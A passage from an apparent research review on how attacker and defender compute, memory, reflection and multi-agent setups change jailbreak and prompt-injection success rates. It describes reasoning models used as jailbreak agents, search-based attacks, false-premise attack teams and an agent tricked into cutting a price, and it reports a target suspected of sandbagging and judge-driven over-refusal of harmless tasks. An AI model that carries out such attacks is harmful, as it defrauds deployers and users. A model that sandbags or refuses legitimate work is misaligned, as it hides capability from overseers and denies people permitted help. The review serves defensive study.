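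Training a model to reason doesn't have to weaken its refusals. OpenAI included adversarial examples when it trained the o1 models, which resisted automated attacks better than earlier models did. The small models in Kini's comparison came from training that mostly rewarded good reasoning and did nothing to preserve the original model's refusals. Comparisons of defenders should therefore separate the effect of learning to reason from the effect of reasoning for longer, because learning to reason can weaken refusals enough to cancel the gains from longer reasoning.

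Longer reasoning also doesn't reliably remove behaviour that an attacker planted during training. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), attackers tampered with the reasoning examples in a model's training data. One planted behaviour, inserting advertisements, appeared about 80% of the time however long the model reasoned, although longer reasoning improved the model's scores on ordinary benchmarks. Longer reasoning affected other planted behaviours differently.

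### Reasoning models as attackers

Attackers have to plan a conversation, interpret refusals and hide their goal, and reasoning models seem suited to these tasks. In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. For each of 70 harmful requests, every attacker had one ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets. Three models, two of which were also among the targets, scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed help that a layperson could follow.

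The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a reply that scored 5 from any target in at least one of 36 conversations. If the conversations were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only about 9% per conversation would produce the same figure. Depending on the subject, between 2.3% and 7.9% of individual replies scored a 5.

The separate figures for attackers and targets are more useful, although they still count a request as broken if any conversation broke it.

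| Attacker | Requests broken, across nine targets |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 13% |

| Selected targets | Requests broken, across four attackers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Resistance varied widely between targets. Claude 4 Sonnet gave full help with only two of 70 requests, even against four attackers. Llama 3.1 70B resisted about as well as o4-mini, although only o4-mini is a reasoning model. As with Panfilov's early Llama models, safety training probably explains more of the differences between targets than reasoning does.

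Hagendorff and colleagues argue that reasoning was essential to the attacks. As a check, they gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason before answering, and only 4 of 900 replies scored a 5. The comparison is reasonable because DeepSeek built R1 and V3 from the same base model, but it used only ten of the requests. It also measures the effect of training an attacker to reason, rather than the effect of longer reasoning. The researchers didn't vary how long any attacker reasoned, so the results don't show how much an attacker would gain from reasoning twice as long.

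Learning to reason isn't enough to make a model an effective attacker. Qwen3 235B, for example, sometimes tried to prevent the jailbreak instead of carrying it out. It also often told the target which tactics it planned to use, and revealing its reasoning hurts an attacker, just as it can hurt a defender.

The attackers also needed help from people. They apparently failed when their instructions contained only a brief order to jailbreak the target. The instructions that worked suggested persuasive strategies and ways to handle refusals, and the attackers mostly followed them. This somewhat weakens the paper's claim that reasoning models let non-experts jailbreak other models, at least until someone publishes the instructions.

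Hagendorff and colleagues found that a simple defence worked surprisingly well. They added a fixed reminder to every message the target received, instructing it to refuse firmly if it had been asked for harmful help earlier in the conversation. Only 5 of 900 messages from DeepSeek-R1 then drew a response scored 5. The reminder prompts the target to consider its policy at the right moment, which reasoning is supposed to do without a prompt. However, the researchers didn't measure how many innocent requests the reminder would block, and the attacker had no chance to prepare for it.

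### Using search to strengthen a weak attacker

An attacker can use more inference compute even if its model hasn't learned to reason. *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a guided search built from ordinary models. At each step, one model writes 16 candidate attacks, and the program ranks them by how likely the target is to begin a compliant answer to each. A model then explains why the better candidates worked, another turns the explanation into new instructions for writing attacks, and the search continues from the most promising instructions found so far. A full search runs for 15 steps and sends the target 240 attacks per request.

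The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) against Meta's Llama-3-8B on 50 harmful requests. PAIR and TAP-T are older methods that also revise their attacks, but without access to the target's probabilities.

| Attack method | Weaker attacking model (Vicuna-13B) | Stronger attacking model (Mixtral) |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 20% | 66% |
| TAP-T | 18% | 76% |
| Guided search | 64% | 88% |

The weaker model with guided search did almost as well as the stronger model with PAIR. So an attacker can use more computation to make up for part of a capability gap. The gap formula from Panfilov and colleagues does not account for computation.

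The benefit of more computation also depends on how the attacker uses it. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR against another target for 15 rounds instead of its usual three, it succeeded on only two more requests. Guided search achieved 37% of its successes after the third round. The difference is probably that PAIR's feedback shows only that an attempt failed, while guided search also measures how close the attempt came to succeeding.

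Guided search needs probabilities that are rarely available from commercial models. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore searched against three open models and tried all the resulting attacks on o1-preview. At least one attack worked for 56% of requests, compared with 16% for PAIR and 20% for TAP. Sending only the best attack found against a single open model worked 10% to 14% of the time, so much of the 56% comes from having many attempts. Still, the result shows that a guided search using weaker models can get past a reasoning model's defences.

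Wallace and colleagues also found that more attacker compute generally raised the attack success rate against a more recent defender from the GPT-5 series, especially when the attacker could learn from each failed attempt.

### Raising both budgets at once

No published experiment appears to have lengthened the reasoning of both the attacker and the defender. Zaremba and colleagues came closest. They plotted the attacker's number of attempts, or the length of its text, against how long the defender reasoned, but they didn't vary how long the attacking model reasoned.

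A direct test would use one model in both roles and run each role at, say, five reasoning budgets between 1,000 and 256,000 tokens. Pairing every attacker budget with every defender budget would make 25 contests, all with the same mix of harmful and honest requests, the same judge and the same limit on attempts. Comparing the five contests with equal budgets would show which side gains when both reason for longer.

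Experiments that change only one side can still narrow down the answer. In this invented example, they supply three of the four ASRs:

| | Defender reasons briefly | Defender reasons at length |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker reasons briefly | 30% | 10% |
| Attacker reasons at length | 50% | Unknown |

If longer reasoning never hurts the side that uses it, the missing figure must lie between 10% and 50%. This range includes the original 30%, so either side could gain. If the two effects add in logits, the missing figure is about 21%, which would favour the defender. But the effects may not be additive, because a long-reasoning defender might see through exactly the tricks that a long-reasoning attacker invents, or the attacker's best plans might work only on a defender that thinks hard enough to follow them.

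The range is more informative when the defender's reasoning has no effect. The top right figure is then also 30%, so the missing figure lies between 30% and 50%. Zaremba's and Wu's groups both found roughly this situation for harmful requests under vague policies. In such cases, longer reasoning on both sides should either leave the balance unchanged or help the attacker.

In Wu's prompt injection results, raising QwQ-32B's reasoning limit 160-fold cut the attacker's odds of success by a factor of about 5.6, or roughly a fifth per doubling. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker would gain an advantage if its own doubling raised its odds by more than about 26%. An attacker that can use the extra compute for a second independent attempt passes this threshold without reasoning any better, because two independent attempts at least double the odds of one. An outsider who can plant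 only one email would have to get the 26% from a better-planned injection.

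## Reflection and repeated attempts

An attacker with enough compute for a second attempt can also read the reply to its first one and change its approach. This reflection doesn't change the model's weights. A defender can reflect too, by reviewing past attacks and changing its rules. Most experiments let only the attacker reflect, which exaggerates its advantage. A defender that also remembers past attacks can offset much of what the attacker gains from reflection, though how much depends on the policy.

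At the airline, the attacker tells a story, reads the reply, works out why the story failed and writes a better one. If the refund model answers that the flight left on time, the attacker learns that the model checks the flight record, and might next claim that the record is wrong. The defender's process starts after a breach, when the airline or another copy of its model reads the conversation that led to the forbidden refund and adds a rule or filter that would have stopped it. The defender then tests the change on the old attack and on some honest requests.

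Deployed defences usually lack such a loop. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi et al., 2026) points out that the attacker keeps learning about a defence that learns nothing from the attacks it blocks or misses.

### What attackers gain by remembering

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) presents a benchmark of 21 scenarios built around this imbalance. In each scenario, the defender has a job, the attacker writes some of the text the defender reads, and a program checks for a breach. In one, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes the rebuttal for a paper whose scores are too low for acceptance. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the program's results, while the defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro played both roles in every pairing, for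 945 battles in total.

| Defender | ASR, first round only | ASR, up to 15 rounds | ASR against its own copy, up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% | 22.9% |

The formula for repeated attempts predicts some rise even if the attacker learns nothing, but the timing of the breaches suggests that it did learn. Only 3 of the 945 battles ended in a breach in the first round. The attacker broke through in about 1.7% of the remaining battles in each of the second and third rounds, and in 0.5% to 0.8% in each later round. An attacker that learns a lot from the first reply and then runs out of easy targets would produce this pattern. However, Jain and colleagues had revised their scenarios so that attacks could emerge over several rounds, so some of the contrast between the first round and the next two comes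 from the benchmark's design.

They also tested memory directly, on three scenarios with Opus and GPT-5.4. Attackers with memory won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers without it won none of 36, though both had 15 attempts per battle. In two of the 13 wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had repaired, which is not really a breach. Opus used its memory much better than GPT-5.4 did and had 11 of the 13 wins. It won five of nine battles against a copy of itself, while GPT-5.4 won none of nine against its own copy.

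The attackers without memory couldn't see the earlier replies or their own earlier messages, so they may have sent nearly the same message 15 times. Some of the gain from memory could therefore come from avoiding repetition rather than from understanding the replies. Showing an attacker its old messages but hiding the replies would separate the two effects.

Wallace and colleagues compared independent and sequential attempts with the same number of queries. Their attacker, an OpenAI model without refusal training, tried to get a GPT-5-series model to break its developer's instructions. The attacker succeeded more often when it could see the result of each attempt before making the next, and this advantage grew with the number of queries. But the testing tool could return more than an outsider would normally see, including comments from a judge and the probabilities of the defender's words.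 The sequential attacker probably also used more compute per query, since it had to read a growing history of earlier attempts.

Some attacks work only if the attacker has a memory of its earlier attempts. In one of OpenAI's exercises, the defender had to protect a secret four-digit PIN, and GPT-Red learned to find it by narrowing down the range. If each reply reveals which half of the remaining range contains the PIN, 14 queries are enough to identify it among 10,000 possibilities. Fourteen independent guesses would have about a 1 in 700 chance of finding it.

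### Whether a copy of the target knows why it refused

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an attacker running on the same model as the defender has special insight into why an attack failed. It split the attacker's loop between a critic, which diagnoses the failure, and a proposer, which writes the next attack. Either role can go to a separate session or to the target itself, in the session where it has just resisted the attack. Within each comparison, every role used the same model.

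| Critic | Proposer | ASR, attacks by the user | ASR, prompt injections | ASR, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate session | Separate session | 73.1% | 49.4% | 57.3% |
| Target | Separate session | 76.0% | 56.8% | 63.2% |
| Target | Target | 53.7% | 42.8% | 46.2% |

The target was a better critic than a separate critic with the same weights. The separate critic had only the record of the failed attempt it was given, while the target's session still contained all its instructions, tool results and, in some systems, its reasoning. To test how much the reasoning mattered, Kang and colleagues removed it from the session before asking the target for a diagnosis. A separate session still wrote the attacks.

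| Target | Attack | ASR with reasoning kept | ASR with reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | By the user | 42% | 25% |
| Opus 4.7 | Prompt injection | 31% | 17% |
| GPT-5.1 | By the user | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.1 | Prompt injection | 82% | 67% |

The drop of 6 to 17 points suggests that much of the useful information is in what the target wrote during that particular attempt. Sharing a model doesn't give an attacker access to that text, so an attacker running on a copy of the airline's model can only make an educated guess about why the refund model refused. A customer could ask the refund model to explain itself in the same chat, although the airline can hide the model's reasoning. Someone who has planted an instruction in an email usually can't ask.

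The target was a poor proposer partly because it refused more often when it had to write the next attack (47.8% of tasks) than when a separate session wrote it (13.9%). Refusal isn't the only cause, since in one setup GPT-5.1 refused only 3.6% of tasks, yet its ASR for attacks by the user fell from 85.5% to 60.6%. Kang and colleagues suspect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing a job badly without saying so. The target might also write worse attacks in the middle of a session full of other work. In either case, an attacker can avoid most of the problem by having a new session write the attacks.

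The same setup, with the target as critic and a separate proposer, also did best in four tests on the newer GPT-5.5. The paper doesn't state how many attempts each attack had, so its rates are hard to compare with others. Its tables also give identical results for attacks by the user in two business areas, apparently a copying error, so the overall averages are safer to rely on than the breakdowns.

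### Giving the defender a memory

Jain and colleagues also gave the defender a memory of the earlier rounds of a battle. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, the attacker's wins fell from 31 of 54 battles to 17. Almost all of this drop came from one of the three scenarios, in which the defender turns a meeting transcript into a to-do list and must leave out an account number. The attacker won 13 of 18 of those battles when the defender had no memory and only 1 of 18 when it did, probably because a defender that has already processed several doctored transcripts is less likely to accept the next one. Memory made little difference when the defender had to protect a previous user's password (13 attacker wins without memory, 11 with it) and none when it had to reject a paper (5 attacker wins in both cases).

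Remembering one conversation wouldn't help the airline much, because a fraudster can start a new chat. The defender in *Self-Evolving Defense* carries its lessons from one conversation to the next:

1. After each conversation, a judge reads everything the defender did and decides whether it caused harm.
2. If it did, a model writes a rule that describes what to look for and how to respond.
3. The system merges the new rule with similar ones, or groups them under a more general rule.
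4. When a new request arrives, the system adds the three most relevant rules, and any general rules above them, to the defender's instructions.

The judge runs on the same model as the defender, and neither is retrained. Le and colleagues tested the method against two attacks that revise their prompts after each reply. The attacks had the same query budget whether or not the defender had a memory.

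| Defender's model | AutoDAN-Turbo, ASR without and with memory | X-Teaming, ASR without and with memory |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98% → 18% | 50% → 8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 30% → 7% | 16% → 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 19% → 10% | 28% → 11% |

Turning past attacks into rules worked better than storing them as examples. On DeepSeek's model, showing the defender examples of past successful attacks cut AutoDAN-Turbo's attack success rate from 98% to 42%. Writing rules from those examples lowered it to 28%, and grouping the rules lowered it to 18%. This may be because new attacks often reword old tricks, which a general rule is more likely to cover than a stored example.

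The memory made the defender modestly less useful to honest users. When Le and colleagues gave the defender a fixed set of rules learned from attacks, its score on harmless tasks in one benchmark fell from 66.9% to 64.7%, and it wrongly refused 5.1% of them, up from none. The score fell further, to 63.1%, when the defender kept learning during those harmless tasks. The judge misclassified some legitimate work as harmful, and the system then wrote rules against it.

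These tests also favoured the defender in some ways. Every attack in a run used the same method, so early lessons were unusually relevant to later attacks. The defender also can't learn from a breach that its judge, which runs on the same model, fails to recognise. And an attacker that knows about the memory could try to fill it with bad rules.

A defender that learns by updating its weights shows a similar pattern. In *CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the attack success rate of prompt injections rose from 27% to 66% when only the attacker adapted, and fell from 29% to 3% when both did.

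A single new rule can help the defender if it addresses the attacker's trick. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph telling the defender to distrust late additions that contradict the main text. In two scenarios where attackers forged someone's authority, their wins fell from 23 of 90 battles to none, even though they still had 15 rounds to find a way around the rule. In the password scenario, attackers won 18 of 45 battles both before and after the rule was added.

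### A repair loop with the same model on both sides

In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a full repair loop on a small pharmacy-management program with ten known flaws. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash played both attacker and defender. In each round, the attacker probed the running program and wrote a report that identified the faulty code and explained the flaw. The defender used the report to write a patch, restarted the program and checked that it still worked, with up to three retries. The attacker then started again on the patched program. Neither side remembered earlier rounds, so only the patched code carried over from one round to the next.

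By the fifth round, the defence held in 90% of the test cases, while the attacker's total of distinct working attacks had risen from five to seven. For comparison, Huang and colleagues ran a team of defending agents with no attacker. In up to 60% of cases, that team stopped an attack only by breaking the program. The repair loop never did this, and it used 18% fewer tokens, probably because the attacker's reports saved the defender a lot of searching.

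The experiment measures how much a software owner can gain by hiring an equally capable attacker who reports the flaws it finds, as a criminal would not. It is only a small demonstration, with ten flaws in one program, but both sides had the same model, and the defender got most of the gain because it patched what the attacker found.

Huang and colleagues also used the loop to improve a filter against jailbreaks, this time with different models on the two sides. The defender rewrote the filter's rules after each round of successful jailbreaks. After four rounds, the filter withstood up to 30 attempts on 45% of harmful requests, up from none. Successful jailbreaks took 11 attempts on average, up from 1.5 before the loop began. The filter blocked almost none of the harmless prompts in the test. The gap between 90% and 45% may come from the difference between patching software and discouraging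 a trick, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Whether reflection or the test rules favour attackers

A fair test would compare contests in which neither side has memory with contests in which both do. Nobody seems to have published one, but two of the experiments by Jain and colleagues overlap enough to make a rough comparison. The table gives wins for an Opus 4.6 attacker against Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 defenders, with up to 15 rounds per battle.

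| Who remembers earlier rounds | Account number in meeting notes | Previous user's password |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Attacker only | 7 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Both, but the attacker's instructions say the defender forgets | 0 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| Both, and the attacker's instructions say the defender remembers | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |

In the meeting-notes scenario, the attacker gained only because the defender had to forget. When both sides remembered, the attacker went back to winning none of its battles. In the password scenario, the attacker gained even when both sides remembered. The size of that gain is unclear, because the instructions in the bottom row seem to have weakened the attacker on their own. Across all the scenarios and defenders in that experiment, an attacker with those instructions won only 2 of 54 battles against defenders that forgot.

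One recorded battle suggests why memory helped so little with the password. Opus refused a request for the login details, then printed the password while explaining how to encode it for a web address. It applied the rule against revealing the password to the request but not to its own explanation. Remembering earlier attacks can make a defender more cautious, but it doesn't prevent this kind of mistake. A filter that searches every reply for the password would catch it.

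The numbers are very small and the scenarios were hand-picked, but the results fit the other evidence. The usual test rules probably account for most of the attacker's measured gain from reflection, and the rest depends on whether the defender can learn anything about the next attack from past ones.

Those rules are fairly realistic in one respect, however, because an attacker can reflect on its attempts where the defender can't learn from them. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-Red attack a vending machine in OpenAI's office that an AI agent ran as a business. GPT-Red first tried many messages in a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. An airline that limits each customer to five attempts, or learns from every breach, is not protected from the hundreds of attempts an attacker makes on its own copy of the model.

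Rehearsal works best when the copy closely matches the target. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 successful battles. The messages worked again in 67% of trials against the same model, but in only 12% against the other two models. An attacker using the same model as the airline can therefore practise usefully on its own copy. Private rules based on the airline's own breaches would make that copy a less reliable guide, as long as the refund model doesn't reveal them.

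## Adding more agents to either side

An attacker that can rehearse on a copy of the airline's refund model can also run many copies of its own model at once. Extra agents can make parallel attempts, split the work of a single attempt, or check other agents' actions. Splitting the work can help either side. Parallel attempts help attackers directly, because only one has to succeed. Extra checkers help the defender only if they catch attacks that the existing ones miss.

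Suppose a false story has a 10% chance of getting past the airline's one checker. The attacker then adds a second, independent attempt, and the airline adds a second checker that also misses 10% of attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the chance that an attack passes both checkers:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the checkers' chances of missing the attack, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. The checkers miss attacks independently if *r* is 0 and miss the same ones if *r* is 1.

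| Correlation between the checkers' misses | Chance that one attempt passes both | Chance that at least one of two attempts does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% |
| 0.46 | 5.1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 11% |
| 1 | 10% | 19% |

The attacker's chance was 10% before either side added an agent, so adding one to each side helps the defender if the correlation is below about 0.46 and the attacker if it is higher.

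### Teams of attackers

The GPT-4o attacker that got an airline's model to break its rules in 70% of single attempts was part of a team that Nakash and colleagues call CRAFT. Before the conversation starts, one agent finds the parts of the policy that affect the request, another chooses a false premise that would justify it, and a third lists facts to withhold. A fourth agent then talks to the airline's model. The ordinary attacker used for comparison made the same forbidden requests without a plan or access to the policy.

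The table shows the pairs in which the attacker that did the talking ran on the same model as the target.

| Model on both sides | Ordinary attacker, one attempt | Ordinary attacker, four attempts | CRAFT, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.5% | 63.3% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.3 | 28.7% | 45.0% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.5% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 58.8% | 65.0% | 75.0% |

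CRAFT's planning agents always ran on Llama-3.3, so the Llama pair is the only one in which every agent used the same model. The team also gained the most with that pair, about 31 points. GPT-4o-mini gained nothing from Llama's plans, perhaps because it carried them out poorly.

The four-attempt column shows how well an attacker could do by running four ordinary attempts in parallel instead of using a team. One attempt by the team beat four ordinary attempts on three of the five models, roughly matched them on DeepSeek-V3 and did worse on GPT-4o-mini. The team's attempt probably also used less compute, since the planners work only before the conversation, while each extra attempt adds a conversation of up to 30 turns.

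However, CRAFT's lead depends more on its plan than on its number of agents. With GPT-4o on both sides, the ASR fell from 70.0% to 46.6% without the agent that chooses the false premise, and to 55.0% without the one that reads the policy. Removing the agent that lists facts to avoid lowered it only to 67.5%, a difference of two conversations out of 80. A single model that read the policy and planned before it spoke might do nearly as well, but Nakash and colleagues don't report testing one.

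CRAFT succeeded on 6.7% of requests against the shop's identity check, while the ordinary attacker succeeded on none. Both sides used GPT-4o, and each attacker had four attempts at each request.

*From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of dividing up an attack, with the same model in every role, including the target. The attackers had to reword messages such as spam so that the target classified them as harmless, with up to eight rounds of feedback. In the larger team, one agent explained why the target had caught the message, another turned the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrote the text. In the simpler version, one agent did all three jobs. Both versions also had a separate agent that checked whether the message had kept its meaning.

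With GPT-4o, the larger team raised the ASR on one collection of spam from 25% to 52%, but gained at most five points on the other four tasks. It cost 7 cents per message, compared with 1.5 cents for the simpler version. With Llama-3-70B, the larger team did better on hateful and toxic messages, while the simpler version had the higher ASR on both spam collections. That lead is doubtful, because many of the simpler version's successful rewrites had lost much of the original message. A spammer with a fixed budget would usually do better running the simpler version on more messages.

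Comparisons of attack teams often don't account for how many interactions each team uses. *MT-JailBench* (2026) accounts for this by testing attack methods under a common limit of ten interactions as well as under their usual budgets.

The best design can also depend on the task. In *No One Architecture Fits All* (Shaikh, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents, one planning and one acting, attacked simulated computer networks. A pair trained by reinforcement learning disrupted a network of 100 machines in 81% of trials, against 50.5% for the best pair of language models. On a network of 1,010 machines, the language models succeeded in 55% of trials and the trained pair in none.

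### Helpers on both sides

Nakash and colleagues tried three defences against CRAFT. The first was an instruction to the defender to rank the policy above anything the customer said. The second repeated the whole policy before every reply. The third used an agent, working in the same way as CRAFT's policy reader, to pick out the parts of the policy relevant to the request, and repeated only those. With GPT-4o on both sides, these defences lowered CRAFT's attack success rate from 70.0% to 57.5%, 52.5% and 36.2% respectively.

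The defence with the policy reader allows a comparison between contests where neither side has helpers and contests where both do. The attacker was always GPT-4o, with one attempt.

| Target | No helpers | CRAFT's helpers only | CRAFT's helpers and the defender's policy reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 42.5% | 70.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.2% | 71.2% | 38.8% |
| Llama-3.3 | 47.5% | 67.5% | 55.0% |
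| DeepSeek-V3 | 52.5% | 53.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 52.5% | 80.0% | 71.2% |
| Average | 50.2% | 68.5% | 51.5% |

On average, adding helpers to both sides barely changed the ASR. In the one pair where both sides used the same model, the ASR fell from 42.5% to 36.2%, a slight gain for the defender that amounts to five conversations out of 80. With four attempts per request, the attacker gained, as the average ASR rose from 69% without helpers to 76% with them. The attacker also had three helpers to the defender's one. Still, CRAFT's large lead over an ordinary attacker is weak evidence of what happens when the defender can also add an agent.

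Defenders can divide a conversation among agents more fully than this. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) describes a team of four agents that delays attackers and feeds them decoys. When the researchers built the team step by step, adding a coordinator noticeably reduced jailbreaks, because the coordinator stopped one agent from refusing a request while another pretended to help. They attribute most of the full team's benefit to its shared record of the attack.

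Adding agents that only do ordinary work doesn't reliably make a system safer or more vulnerable. *OMNI-LEAK* (2026) tested prompt injections against four versions of a company assistant, ranging from a single database agent to a coordinator with several specialists. For most models, vulnerability didn't consistently rise or fall with the number of agents. The comparison is rough because the attacker's goal had to differ between some versions.

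### Stacking filters

*ACEA* compares a filter that asks a model one yes-or-no question about each message with a three-stage filter. The three-stage filter looks for suspicious patterns in the message, has a model score it for harmful intent, and then searches the target's reply for confidential data. Only the scoring stage depends on a model's judgement. The table gives the ASR per round for each filter, using Mistral Large and then Ministral 3B, which is about forty times smaller, as the filter's model.

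| Target | One-question filter (large, small) | Three-stage filter (large, small) |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 63%, 70% | 0%, 0% |
| GPT-4o | 4%, 13% | 0%, 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0%, 0% | 3%, 0% |

When Ministral 3B was both the target and the filter's model, switching from the one-question filter to the three-stage filter prevented all 21 breaches. Keeping the one-question filter but running it on the much larger model prevented only two. Using different kinds of checks therefore helped far more than running the same check on a larger model. However, the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the number of stages or from what they do, because only the three-stage filter reads the reply.

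Most of the figures come from a single run of 30 rounds with one attacker. A filter that let through 5% of attacks would have about a 21% chance of blocking every attack over 30 independent rounds. When the researchers ran the weakest filter against GPT-4o three times, they got 20%, 0% and 20%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference between 0 and 21 breaches in the Ministral row, but it might explain the smaller differences in the other rows. Every round was an attack, so the runs don't measure how many honest users each filter would block.

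A filter may also get credit for stopping attacks that the target itself refused. In one 30-round run, the one-question filter blocked nothing, and the target refused all 30 attacks.

Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model, and tested how much each one contributed. Their main attack used knowledge of the safeguard in place to search for a way past it. It succeeded on 74% of harmful requests with no safeguard and on 3% with a guard model, a separate model trained to recognise harmful text. A safeguard that sent the target several scrambled copies of the request and took a vote lowered the rate to 65%. The other five had no clear effect. One of them, a probe that reads the target's internal activity, distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the attacks.

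Even the guard model's strength depended on the attack. An attacker model that rewrote its own prompts got 19% of requests past the guard, although it had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

### When nobody is responsible

Agents in a team can each see a problem and leave it to the others. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, and *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) measured it in teams of Claude models. The paper compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. There was no attacker and no hidden deceiver in the team.

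In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Programs built by teams missed more cases than those built by single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but 5 points or less for two less capable models.

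A stronger model doesn't always widen the gap. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis task. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they noticed. Statistically adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the estimated gap from 24 points to 4. The same behaviours appeared in the news task, but they consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

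Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions stressed safety. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety didn't close the sepsis gap either. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked much better. The most reliable measure combined a safety lead with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

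An airline that splits refunds among several agents could apply this by making one agent responsible for all payments and letting it stop any of them. These teams faced only a conflict between goals, so their results don't show how such an agent would handle a fraudster. Results might also differ for models from other developers.

### How many checkers a panel is really worth

Checkers that take full responsibility can still share blind spots, just as two searches with the same model tend to find the same software flaws. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. In its simplest form, their measure is

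(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions if their errors are independent. If the actual figure is 91%, they score (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also accounts for whether the models give the same wrong answer and how confident they are.

Goel and colleagues measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on two sets of multiple-choice questions, comparing models of similar accuracy from different developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If that continues, replacing every checker on a panel with a stronger model will improve each checker but make their mistakes more alike.

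They also found that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Qwen2.5-72B rated 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). The preference remained after they adjusted for accuracy. A copy of the refund model may therefore judge the refund model's decisions leniently.

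A standard approximation converts correlated checkers into an equivalent number of independent ones. If each checker's error has variance *v*, the average error of *n* independent checkers has variance *v*/*n*. If every pair correlates at *r*, the variance is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The number of independent checkers that would give the same variance is therefore

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten checkers whose errors have a correlation *r* of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent checkers. A hundred are equivalent to 1.98, and adding more can never raise the figure above 1/*r*, which is 2.

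Three papers from 2026 apply this formula to panels of AI judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product data. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had judges choose the better of two answers.

| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Number of judges | Equivalent independent judges |
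|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 21 | 2.6 |
| Hossain, five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 |
| Hossain, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Hossain, six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 |

Checkers from different companies evidently still make correlated errors. The three leading models in the fourth row come from three developers and have the highest correlation in the table. Using different families still helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families.

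The equivalent number doesn't measure accuracy, as Hossain and colleagues stress. Their three leading models were right 93.3% of the time by majority vote, compared with 91.5% for the more varied panel of 11. In Kohli's tests, the best single judge roughly matched or beat the majority vote of all nine. An airline with one very good checker could make its decisions worse by letting several mediocre ones outvote it.

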